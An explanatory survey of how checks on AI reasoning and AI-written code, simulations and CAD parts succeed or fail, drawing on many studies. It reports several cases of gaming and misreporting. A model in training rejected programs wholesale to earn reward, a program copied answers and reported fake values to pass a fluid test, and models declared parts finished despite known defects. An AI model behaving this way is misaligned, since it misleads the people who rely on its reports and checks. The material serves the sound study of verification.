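The probe catches many errors that leave every equation true. It refuted 81.4% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly or solved a misread version of the question. But it also refuted 45.5% of the correct traces.

### Interpreting a match or a mismatch

A mismatch proves only that the procedure in the trace and the model's answer to the changed question disagree, and either may be wrong. If a correct trace predicts 93 usable chairs but the model mistakenly answers 83, the probe refutes the correct trace. This could have happened often with LLaMA, which answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly.

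A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a refutation here, whereas in an equation check the refutation is usually stronger. A pass multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by 3.3, while a refutation multiplies the odds that it is wrong by only 1.8. An unreliable model can produce a mismatch in many ways, but it will seldom match the predicted number by chance. Hegde counts a pass in a trace's favour but does not count a refutation against it.

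Hegde expects a stronger model to cause fewer false refutations but did not test one. Some would probably remain even with a perfect model. In a separate test on 1,500 training traces, the programs built from correct traces predicted the true answer to the changed question 77.9% of the time. In the other 22.1% of cases, the check would have refuted a correct trace even if the model had answered the changed question correctly. The trace may have skipped a step, for instance, or the software may have matched a number to the wrong quantity.

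The probe does not catch a misreading that the model repeats on both questions. If the model again adds tables and chairs when the numbers change, it answers 18. The program also predicts 18, so the wrong trace passes.

This probably explains most of the 95 wrong traces that passed. In the test on training traces, programs built from wrong traces predicted the true answer to the changed question 7.2% of the time. At that rate, programs from about 42 of the 579 wrong traces would do the same, so in at least 53 of the 95 passes the program and the model agreed on a wrong answer. More wrong traces would pass this way if the model's mistakes were more systematic.

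The probe can also miss an arithmetic slip. If a trace has the right plan but writes 60 − 7 = 54, the program redoes the subtraction correctly for the new numbers, and the trace can pass. Recomputing the original equation would catch this, so it makes sense to use both checks. Hegde combined the probe with a score based on the trace's own equations, structure and wording. The chance that a random wrong trace was rated more suspicious than a random correct one rose from 74.0% to 77.3%. This estimate is exploratory because Hegde tried different ways of weighting the two scores on the same test questions.

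### Counterexamples to general claims

Some steps are claims about every case, such as "this formula works for all positive numbers". *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a claim as a set of conditions and a conclusion that must be true of every input that meets them. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but makes the conclusion false.

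The claim that every odd number above 1 is prime fails at 9, which is odd but not prime. Neither 8 nor 7 is a counterexample, because 8 is not odd and 7 is prime. A program searching for counterexamples therefore has to test whether each case meets the claim's conditions and whether the conclusion holds for it. If it tests both correctly, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, however many other cases agree with it.

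Counterexamples can be very hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, refuted in 2026 after 87 years, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. No map can do that if the first sends two different points to the same point.

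In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao presents a map in three variables, found with the AI model Fable, that refutes the conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

A computer algebra system can confirm both facts almost instantly. Finding the map by brute force would have been much harder because, by Tao's calculation, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. The counterexample refutes the conjecture for three or more variables, but the two-variable case remains open.

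### Inputs that break a program

"This program solves the problem" is also a general claim, because the program must give the right output for every input the problem allows. Sinha and colleagues used such claims to build REFUTE, a collection of 324 wrong programs from the contest site Codeforces. A model sees the problem and a wrong program, and must write code that generates an input on which the program fails. Software then checks that the input is legal and compares the wrong program's output with that of a correct solution.

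The best model in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke at most 8.9% of the programs. Showing it the correct solution raised this only to 9.3%. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve 48.7% of the problems those programs were meant to solve. Part of that gap arises because they favoured programs that passed many tests before failing, and removed 58 that random inputs could break.

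The models were also asked to find counterexamples by random search. Each model wrote a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple solution, then looked for an input on which the simple solution and the wrong program disagreed. On average, 35% of attempts ended with an invalid counterexample. In 86% of those cases the simple solution was itself wrong, and in the rest the input was illegal. This kind of search therefore needs a trustworthy reference solution. When it used the true solution, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%.

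Newer models are far better at finding inputs that break incorrect programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) tested models on 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% of these without running any code, and the best model broke 77.0%. The two best models of early 2025 had succeeded only about 4% of the time on programs of this kind in REFUTE. The two studies used different programs and procedures, but that is unlikely to account for such a large change.

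Training helps smaller models too. Deng and colleagues gave a model with 35 billion parameters tools for running code and trained it to judge programs. Across two collections, its success rate at finding inputs that broke wrong programs rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. In an earlier trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model largely stopped running tests, because 85% of the training programs were wrong and it could score well by rejecting them. The final training gave most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program.

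A collection of only wrong programs can't be used to test whether a model recognises correct ones, so the researchers built another collection with two wrong programs for every correct one. After training, the model's verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%. Rejecting every program would have been right about 67% of the time. When the model accepts a program, it is still only predicting that the program is correct, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove correctness.

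### Legal inputs and correct reference answers

A solution is not refuted if it fails on an input that violates the problem's stated conditions. For example, if a problem states that the network has no loops, a program can fail on a network with a loop and still be correct.

This mistake is common. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had five AI agents write difficult inputs for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. They ran these inputs on 20,375 programs that the site had accepted and confirmed that 906 were faulty. They discarded another 1,094 suspected programs because every input that made them fail violated the problem's constraints.

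Wrong reference answers also caused false alarms. Xie and colleagues used the output that eight accepted solutions agreed on as the expected output, but all eight could share an error. For one agent, a vote among a larger sample of accepted programs overturned 125 findings, 123 of them on a single problem.

The program that decides whether an input is legal can also be wrong. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has a model test this program before relying on it. The model writes illegal inputs, which the program should reject, and unusual legal ones, such as those of the smallest allowed size, which it should accept. If the program gets either kind wrong, the system repairs it. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems where deciding legality was itself a hard computation.

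### Counterexamples to mathematical statements

Removing a condition from a theorem can produce a false statement for training. For example, the earlier claim that a is less than b whenever a² is less than b² is true for positive numbers but false without that condition. Any counterexample must violate the removed condition, since otherwise it would refute the original theorem too. The new statement may still be true, however, because the condition may have been unnecessary.

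Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues used this method to make 4,707 false statements in undergraduate algebra and analysis (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, 2026). For each statement, a language model wrote a short program that tests a proposed counterexample and reports separately whether each remaining condition holds and whether the conclusion fails. One of the researchers audited 177 verdicts and agreed with 173. Two of the 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted were invalid.

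Training with these programs raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 30% to 50% on 201 new statements. Six commercial models scored between 42% and 58%. The kind of training also affected how well the model recognised true theorems. The original model recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true. After training only to imitate sample counterexamples, it recognised none and invented counterexamples instead. Further training raised the figure to 65% when the model was rewarded only if the conclusion failed for its proposed example, whether or not the conditions held. The figure reached only 34% when the reward also gave partial credit for meeting the conditions.

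*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires a formal proof. One model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and another writes a proof in Lean that a counterexample exists. Lean then checks the proof. To train the two models, the researchers produced about 575,000 candidate problems by removing conditions from formal theorems. Some of these problems may have no counterexample.

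One of Li and colleagues' tests comes close to checking a trace. It contains about 3,000 formal statements that arose as reasoning steps while another system solved mathematical problems. The trained models disproved 213 of these at the first attempt and 295 within nine attempts, compared with 144 and 234 for the best existing provers. The trained models' results are only about 7% and 10% of the collection, but Li and colleagues note that the collection contains inaccuracies, so these percentages don't show what share of the false steps the models caught.

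The proof doesn't have to use the counterexample that the first model proposed. Lean confirms only that some counterexample exists, so the proposal may be wrong even when the proof is valid. The proof still refutes the statement, but the wrong proposal can earn a reward in training.

Another of their tests uses faulty Lean translations of correct theorems. The system disproved 174 of about 3,000 on the first attempt, while the best existing prover disproved 111. A counterexample here reveals an error in the translation rather than in the theorem.

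### Refuting a misstated conjecture

People also leave out conditions when they write for other people. A counterexample may then refute the claim as written but not the claim the author intended.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. The researchers made up to three passes, each time giving the unresolved conjectures and the earlier attempts to another model. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new copy of the model that produced each result then reviewed it, and 84% of the results passed. No experts checked the results, and the copy may repeat the original model's mistakes.

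Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single point. An author might mean to exclude such cases without saying so. The models had instructions to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but their answers often included wording such as "refutes the conjecture exactly as stated".

The reviewing models attributed a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two passes to imprecise wording. One review described a result as "exploitation of a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis", meaning that the conjecture left out a standard technical condition. About 60% of the counterexamples from those passes were ones a specialist would routinely try. The last pass covered only the conjectures that the first two had failed to refute, and five of its six counterexamples required a less obvious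 construction.

Jenne and colleagues point out that the missing conditions often appear elsewhere in a paper, or are conventions that specialists take for granted. The same is true of conditions missing from steps in a trace, such as the claim about a² and b² in a problem about lengths. A checker that finds a counterexample with a negative length can add the condition that lengths are positive and search again. The models in the study also often suggested changes to the conjecture that would exclude their own counterexamples.

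## Wrong steps that pass the checks

A step may still be wrong even if a check finds no conflict. Several research teams have looked for remaining errors in work that ran, passed its checks or came with a proof.

### Wrong answers without a false equation

Hegde, who devised the changed-input probe, also used software rules to classify 1,068 wrong first attempts at grade-school word problems. The attempts again came from LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

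| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, carried out with correct arithmetic | 23.8% |
| Misread question, solved correctly as misread | 23.7% |
| Computation error within a good plan | 12.7% |
| Missing intermediate value | 10.7% |
| Symbols set up but never solved | 8.8% |
| No clear type | 8.2% |
| No engagement with the question | 6.8% |
| Unfinished trace | 5.2% |

Software could find no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong first attempts, so a program that recomputes every line would pass those attempts. It found at least one in the other 32.9%, which is near the low end of the range that Elimelech and colleagues reported for their SymPy checker.

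The detector whose score Hegde combined with the probe checks the wording and also whether the equations are true, whether the trace uses the numbers in the question, whether it computes the quantity asked for, and whether every number comes from the question or an earlier step. It flagged 28% of the traces that misread the question, 18.3% of the correct traces, and only 12% of those with a wrong plan, so a flag was weak evidence that a trace was correct rather than wrongly planned.

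One of the traces that the detector cleared answers this problem: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three for breakfast and bakes muffins with four, and she sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make? She has 9 eggs left to sell, so the answer is $18. The trace has four equations:

1. 16 × 3 = 48
2. 48 − 3 = 45
3. 45 − 4 = 41
4. 2 × 41 = 82

All four are true. The trace uses every number in the question and ends with an amount of money, as it should. The mistake is the first multiplication, which doesn't correspond to anything in the problem.

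Whether a unit check catches the mistake depends on how the translation labels the 3. If it labels both the 16 and the 3 as eggs, their product is 48 "square eggs". The next line subtracts 3 eggs, so the units don't match and the check refutes the subtraction. But if it labels the 3 in the first line as a bare count, as in "three times as many", the product is 48 eggs and the subtraction passes. The remaining lines pass too, since $2 per egg times 41 eggs is $82.

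A stricter program could require the same label for the 3 in both lines. That would expose the mistake either way, because one can't subtract a bare 3 from 48 eggs. But the International System of Units treats every count as a pure number, so all four lines pass under that convention.

A limit on the values would work better here, because Janet can't have 41 eggs left if she started with 16. The comparison takes one line of code, but someone has to supply the rule that eating and baking only reduce the number of eggs.

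### Evidence from stronger models

LLaMA-2-7B-chat is weak by current standards, so the 67.1% may not apply to newer models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause of those that remain. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial reasoning, classifies GPT-5's errors on accounting questions. In 39% of them, the model set the problem up correctly but applied the wrong principle, and in 31% it confused two related concepts. Only 20% were calculation mistakes. In 15% of the errors, GPT-5 reached the right answer and then made up a rule to justify switching to a wrong answer.

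*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar breakdown for mathematics problems: 230 logical errors, 185 errors in understanding the problem, 135 in arithmetic or algebra (23% of the total), and 32 in knowledge of concepts. The three studies use different categories, tasks and models, so the exact percentages aren't comparable, but recomputation alone would miss most of the errors in each.

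### Simulations of the wrong physics

A simulation can run and settle on a solution even if it is solving the wrong equations, so engineers who accept it once it does so, as they often do, are relying on a weak check. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulations run but solve the wrong equations in MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating systems such as heat flow, mechanical stress and fluids in rock. A MOOSE input file lists the equation terms, boundary conditions, materials and starting values.

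One example is a simulation of a substance spreading through a plate with a hole in it. The request specifies that nothing passes through the wall of the hole. If the input file makes the wall absorb the substance instead, the simulation still runs and produces a plausible picture. The same is true if the file omits the source of the substance, gives the plate a uniform material, starts from the wrong initial state, or solves for the final steady state when the request was for the change over time.

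The researchers gave models 220 requests in ordinary technical language and compared the resulting files with reference files written by experts. The two GPT-6 models in the table also wrote their own formal version of each request before writing the file.

| Model | Files that ran | Files that ran but violated the reference | Files that ran and met every requirement checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
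| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

(In the remaining files that ran, the checker found no violation but could not settle every item.)

The GPT models ran with reasoning switched off and might do better with it on. The violations were still serious. Song and colleagues could numerically compare some of the first three models' outputs with a reference solution. Among these, 56 of the 63 files that violated a requirement gave a solution more than 1% away from the reference. The median error was nearly twice the size of the solution. Of the files that met every requirement, 6 of 48 were more than 1% off.

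Each object in a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equations, so the checker that found these violations can read the equations off the file and compare them, item by item, with the intended ones. It does not run the simulation or rely on a language model's judgment. It marks each item "satisfied", "violated" or "unresolved", which correspond to passed, refuted and unchecked.

Song and colleagues tested the checker by altering the expert files in two ways. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two that add up to it. The checker accepted all of them, whereas a direct comparison of the files' contents flagged 742. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The checker flagged 1,286 of these and accepted none. Of the other 27, it left 9 unresolved and could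 not reconstruct an equation for 18.

This is an excellent result, but the planted changes all affect things that the checker compares. The checker does not assess the mesh, the grid of small cells on which MOOSE computes the solution. Two of the files it accepted gave solutions that were off by about 100%, because the important changes in the solution occurred in a layer about 0.3 mm wide and the cells were at least 1 mm across. The expert files for these two requests had even coarser meshes, so their solutions were unreliable too.

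The checker also needs a statement of the intended physics. In the audit, this came from the 220 expert files, although the researchers had to correct 38 reaction terms in 34 of them. In ordinary use there is no expert file, so the model has to extract the statement from the request. If it misreads the request and then writes a file that matches its misreading, the file passes.

The file can also be right when the extracted statement is wrong. After one round of repairs based on the checker's report, 35 of GPT-5.4 mini's files scored worse. In 28 of these, the checker had correctly reported that the file didn't match a faulty statement, and the model added errors to make it match. The researchers then corrected the extracted statements in stages for three models. With the original statements, the checker's report led to worse repairs than telling the model to review its own file, but with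 the corrected ones it led to better repairs for all three.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A proof covers every possible input, but only for the property someone chose to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied this limitation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes an "ensures" clause stating what the code must guarantee, and the verifier tries to prove that the code always satisfies it.

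In one example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification, a rule named "MaxCorrect", requires only that the result is not negative. The code ignores the list and returns 0. Since 0 is not negative, the verifier accepts the proof that the code meets the specification, even though the code returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7].

An adequate specification for finding the largest number in a list would require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it. For [5, 3, 7], the first condition rules out 100 and the second rules out 3.

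A verifier can accept a program without proving that it does what the task asks. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 use a 2025 method that writes programs in Dafny and then converts them to Python. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no "ensures" clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a rule in the separate specification. For programs without the clause, the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the code terminates.

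The 1.9% leaves out good guarantees, which a programmer can write directly in the clause without naming a separate rule, so some of the other proofs may not have been empty. The high acceptance rate wasn't evidence that the programs were correct, although 92.6% of them passed the standard tests and 77.4% passed a more demanding set.

The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a rule in the specification. This rules out missing guarantees but not weak ones like "MaxCorrect". Among programs in which every component had such a proof, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but errors in the tests or in converting the code to Rust could also cause them.

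Post2Exe, a method from another benchmark, tests the specification separately from the program. It turns the guarantee into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For the list [5, 3, 7], a good specification accepts 7 and rejects 0, while "MaxCorrect" accepts both. Vempaty and colleagues applied four checks, including this one, to 1,316 programs that had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all four. A program can therefore be right even when its specification is too weak to prove it.

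### Checks that measure too little

Specifications for physical objects can have the same gaps. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write code that builds mechanical parts, such as a flange or a plate with four holes, from descriptions. A program then measured each shape. The researchers counted a "silent failure" when the model produced a valid solid and reported that it had finished, but the part violated at least one requirement.

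Partway through the study, the researchers found that their checks were too lenient and added more measurements, including the depth of each hole, the spacing of bolt holes, the centre of mass and the volume. When they regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. Of the 48 silent failures in total, the new checks exposed 17 that the old ones had missed.

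In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an 8 mm thick plate with four holes that should have gone all the way through but were only 5 mm deep. The original check missed this because it didn't measure hole depth, so tighter tolerances on the other measurements would not have helped. In the main set of 468 attempts, halving every tolerance changed no verdicts.

A mechanical engineer on the team later reviewed 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts. Apart from one part with an ambiguous description, the engineer rejected nothing that the improved checks had accepted. However, the sample included only 25 accepted parts. Even if one accepted part in ten were wrong, a sample of 25 would have a 7% chance of containing no wrong parts.

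The models produced 22 silent failures in 156 attempts when they wrote the code in one go, but only 5 when they had to see measurements of the final part before reporting it finished. In one of those five, DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. It noted in its last message that the hole was half the required length, but still reported the part as done.

A check can also measure the right property but give the wrong result. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built hidden tests for large pieces of software written by AI agents, and recorded 28 defects in those tests. Most of the defects caused the tests to reject correct work, but two let incorrect work pass.

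The first was a pass mark of 90%. One task had 13 circuit designs, so 12 correct designs (92%) earned full marks even if a solver had found an input for which the other design gave the wrong output. This threshold makes sense for measurements with some expected error, but not when a single failure proves a design wrong.

The second defect was in a test of fluid simulation. In the flows it tested, fluid should neither appear nor disappear, so a quantity called the divergence should be zero. The test read the value that the program reported instead of calculating it from the simulated flow. One 134-line program copied exact solutions from the task description instead of simulating anything, and always reported a divergence of zero. After the researchers renamed one of its output fields, it passed every check. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the test gave them no credit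 for doing so. Calculating the divergence from the submitted flow would at least avoid relying on the program's own report.

### Causes of false passes

The errors in these studies have six main causes. In each case, the step is consistent with all the information the check uses, so exposing the error requires other information.

| Cause | What the check finds in order | What would expose the error |
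|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Calculations that follow from the misreading | A fresh reading of the original question |
| Wrong plan | Every equation | A second method, or a limit on the answer |
| Wrong variable of the right type | The formula, unit and arithmetic | A record of which object and moment each number describes |
| Missing premise | Consistency with the facts listed so far | The missing fact, or the full conditions of the rule applied |
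| Weak specification | The proof or the test result | Wrong outputs that the specification should reject |
| Shared error | Agreement between the step and its check | A value known independently of both |

**Misread questions.** *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* counts 69 misreadings of figures, tables or graphs and 27 misinterpretations of a stated condition among the errors. A program that starts from the model's notes can't detect either. Sometimes a fresh reading shows that the question has two meanings. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the ambiguous part was an L-shaped bracket with a base of 60 by 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if it stands behind the base, and only the person who wants the bracket can say which is intended. The program used the first reading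 and the engineer used the second, which accounts for 10 of their 14 disagreements.

**Wrong plans.** Even if every step is true, the steps may not answer the question. Zhong and colleagues have a model judge assume that all the earlier steps are right and decide whether the conclusion follows from them. This could catch an answer that contradicts the work before it, like some of GPT-5's last-minute switches. It would probably not help with the duck eggs, because $82 follows if Janet starts with 48 eggs. Solving the problem again by a different method would help in that case.

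**Wrong variables.** Zi and colleagues created a wrong-variable error to train their scorer by replacing an initial velocity with a final one. The MOOSE checker can detect some swaps because the statement of the intended physics ties each coefficient to a particular equation. Song and colleagues swapped the coefficients of two equations in seven files, and the checker flagged all seven. But if two substances obey equations of the same form and the file gives them unfamiliar names, the checker can't distinguish them and leaves the items unresolved.

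**Missing premises.** In the logic puzzle described earlier, the program had no clue that contradicted the invented claim that Chris drinks coffee, so it accepted the claim. The missing information can also be a condition on a mathematical rule. Padhi describes a case in which Claude correctly split a sequence into two parts, then applied an operation that is defined only for polynomials, although the parts were ratios of polynomials. A check of the split alone would pass because the error is in the next step. Listing each rule's conditions next to the step that applies it would expose the problem.

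**Weak specifications.** The final answer is also a weak specification for the reasoning behind it, especially when only two answers are possible. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audits models that decide whether a piece of code has a security vulnerability. It tests whether the reasoning fits the code, for instance whether the variables it mentions exist, and whether it supports the verdict. Flaws in the reasoning were as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones, so in that setting a correct verdict is no evidence that the reasoning was sound.

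**Shared errors.** Liu and colleagues generated some of their expected answers with a reference program, then tested the grader by running the same program through it. The outputs matched, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the program's timing of a simulated industrial controller. They found the mistake when three models independently produced identical logs that were one cycle ahead of the reference. An example in the task description also contradicted the reference. They now recommend a test with an expected answer worked out by hand. Agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct either. In another task, four programs computed the same wrong area, and the reference was right.

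Padhi had a similar problem with a chain of five mathematical reductions, each checked only against the one before, so an error in the first would have carried through the rest. A twenty-line script then compared the chain's result with seven values from outside the chain, and all seven agreed.

However, checking against a few known values may not be enough. In another of Padhi's calculations, a wrong bound corrupted a sequence from about the 104th term onwards. The early terms were all correct, and the error showed up only when Padhi fitted a formula to the full sequence. Every error on Padhi's published list was found by comparison with something known independently, and none by rereading, but the list can't include errors that no comparison has yet exposed.

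## Correct steps that are rejected, and the cost of acting on a verdict

A check that requires more than the problem does will reject correct work. In an earlier example, a program refuted a valid subtraction because a model had labelled a dollar amount as a count. The risk is greater when a model writes the whole check, because one unnecessary condition can rule out every correct solution. A system that acts on a wrong rejection may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

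### Conditions that the task does not contain

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models write checks. Each model received the instructions and software environment for a task, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug, and wrote a program to decide whether any proposed solution was acceptable. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. The programs judge whole solutions, but a check on a single step can go wrong in the same way.

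The 19 models wrote checks that rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its checks rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of the valid ones.

The high rejection rates overstate how well the programs check solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such programs catch every error, but they are useless because they can't distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones.

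One banking task was to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The list of permitted operations in GPT-6 Astra's check left out a query that reads the customer's dispute history. The task allows this query, and it changes nothing, but the check classed it as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shopping task, a check used keywords to find three office items. The keywords did not include "headphones", so the check counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Other checks accepted only one way of writing a currency, or forbade changes to files that a correct bug fix could edit.

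The models could test their checks before submitting them, but the tests often missed these faults. In eight of the 16 faulty checks that Yin and colleagues examined, the model had tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. For a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the model confirmed that its check accepted a fix in one file. The check wrongly prohibited changes to another file, but the model never tried a fix there. More tests in the first file would not have exposed the fault, and neither would tests of invalid solutions, which the check is supposed to reject.

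In the other eight cases, the model never saw its check accept a correct solution, but submitted the check anyway. One of these was the banking check, where the model's test of a correct solution failed because it had used up its 20 runs in the task's environment. The researchers chose the 16 checks to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. They suggest tracing every condition back to the instructions and testing valid solutions that differ in permitted ways, but they did not measure how much this helps.

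The reliability of a rejection also depends on the share of solutions that are valid. Suppose a check with GPT-6 Astra's rates receives 100 solutions, half of them valid. It rejects about 47 invalid solutions and 16 valid ones, so about a quarter of its rejections are mistakes. If 90 of the 100 are valid, it rejects about 9 invalid solutions and 29 valid ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. As models improve and produce more valid solutions, an unchanged check's rejections therefore become less reliable.

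### Rules that predict errors without refuting a claim

Checks can also come from examples of right and wrong answers instead of the rules of a task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model write small sets of Python checks from labelled responses in *AutoPyVerifier*. Over 20 rounds, the system showed the model examples that a set had misjudged and asked it to improve the set. The final sets had one to six checks, and their F1 score for predicting whether a response was right was up to 55.0 points higher than the first draft's.

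The best set of rules for AIME problems includes one that rejects any response containing the word "try" 12 or more times. A set for programming problems includes a rule against words such as "probably" and "maybe".

Rules like these may predict errors quite well, because a model that keeps trying new approaches is often stuck and so more likely to give a wrong answer. But they don't test any mathematical claim. A model could try 12 cases, correctly eliminate 11 and find the answer in the last. Replacing "try" with "test" throughout its reasoning would change the verdict without changing the mathematics. A failure is therefore a sign of possible error but doesn't refute any step, and a model rewarded for passing could learn to avoid the word "try".

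Predictive rules may also depend on patterns specific to the model that supplied the examples, in this case GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the finished rule sets on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and many still worked well. But one set, written by GPT-5.4 for tasks involving calls to outside software, fell from an F1 score of 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first draft.

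The checks depend partly on a model's judgement, because a language model extracts the values they use. One of the AIME checks compares the final answer with an extracted value called the "reference answer". If the model has to work out that value itself, the check only compares one model-generated answer with another.

The checks can still be useful as feedback. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft, its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, which is four more problems out of 60. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Many of IFBench's instructions concern format or wording, which a program can test directly. The searches had used the same benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller on new problems.

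### Inspectors that flag sound work

When almost all the work is correct, even a careful inspector may raise mostly false alarms. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote programs for constitutive models, which predict how materials such as rubber and skin respond to stretching. A second language model, the inspector, read each program and judged whether it obeyed nine physical constraints. For example, rotating a piece of rubber must not change the energy stored in it, and that energy must be zero when the rubber is undeformed.

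The researchers then tested the programs numerically over a wide range of deformations. In a random sample of the programs flagged by an inspector using Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, 97% obeyed all the constraints and only one program broke a constraint. The tests could have missed a violation, but they sampled deformations densely, and an error in this type of program usually affects a wide range of deformations.

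Without an inspector, 90% of the programs that Opus wrote obeyed the constraints, so the inspector had few violations to find. Its flags were still uninformative, since about 3% of the flagged sample broke a constraint, compared with 5% of the programs that the inspector approved.

Access to the numerical tests made unfounded flags much rarer. The tests also helped Kimi K2.5, a weaker model that often broke the constraints. Its flags were right 63% of the time without tools and 80% with them. Its finished programs obeyed every constraint 47% of the time with no inspector, 60% with an inspector and 83% with an inspector that had the tests. For Opus, the figures were 90%, 95% and 93%, and differences this small could be chance.

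Tacke and colleagues consider Opus's caution desirable, and it was cheap in their setting, where the inspector without tools added about $0.25 and one extra round of fitting to data per run. They also report that the writing model's next attempt resolved 90% of the violations the Opus inspectors raised. But the inspector's own verdicts determined what counted as resolved, so some of these revisions probably changed sound programs until they passed inspection.

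A false alarm can also come from the reference data. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared statements by language models with entries in scientific databases. One quantity was the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current in a material. A simple comparison flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database values were computed with a method that underestimates band gaps by 1–2 electronvolts, so changing the models' answers to match them would have made the answers less accurate.

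### The precision a retry needs

A false refutation is harmless unless someone acts on it. The simplest response is to have the model try again and keep the new answer, which can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one.

Suppose a check flags N answers with precision π, so that Nπ of them are wrong. Let R be the repair rate, the fraction of the flagged wrong answers that a retry makes right. Let D be the damage rate, the fraction of the flagged right answers that a retry makes wrong. The retries repair NπR answers and damage N(1 − π)D, so the number of right answers changes by

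N[πR − (1 − π)D].

Retrying helps only if πR > (1 − π)D. Adding πD to both sides gives π(R + D) > D, so the precision must satisfy

π > D / (R + D).

If a retry repairs a wrong answer with probability R = 0.12 and damages a correct one with probability D = 0.60 (a value chosen for illustration), retrying helps only when more than 0.60/0.72, or 83%, of flagged answers are wrong. When 90 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, retries repair about 11 and damage 6. When 80 are wrong, they repair about 10 and damage 12, so ignoring the flags would leave more answers correct.

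Hegde, who derived this threshold, measured both rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on grade-school word problems. The detector that reads each trace's equations and wording flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the 67 right ones (D = 74.6%). These rates put the threshold at 85.9%, just below the detector's precision of 87.6%. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 28.4%, a net gain of eight questions that could easily be due to chance.

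The changed-input probe would have done worse as a trigger for retries, because only 80% of the traces it refuted were wrong.

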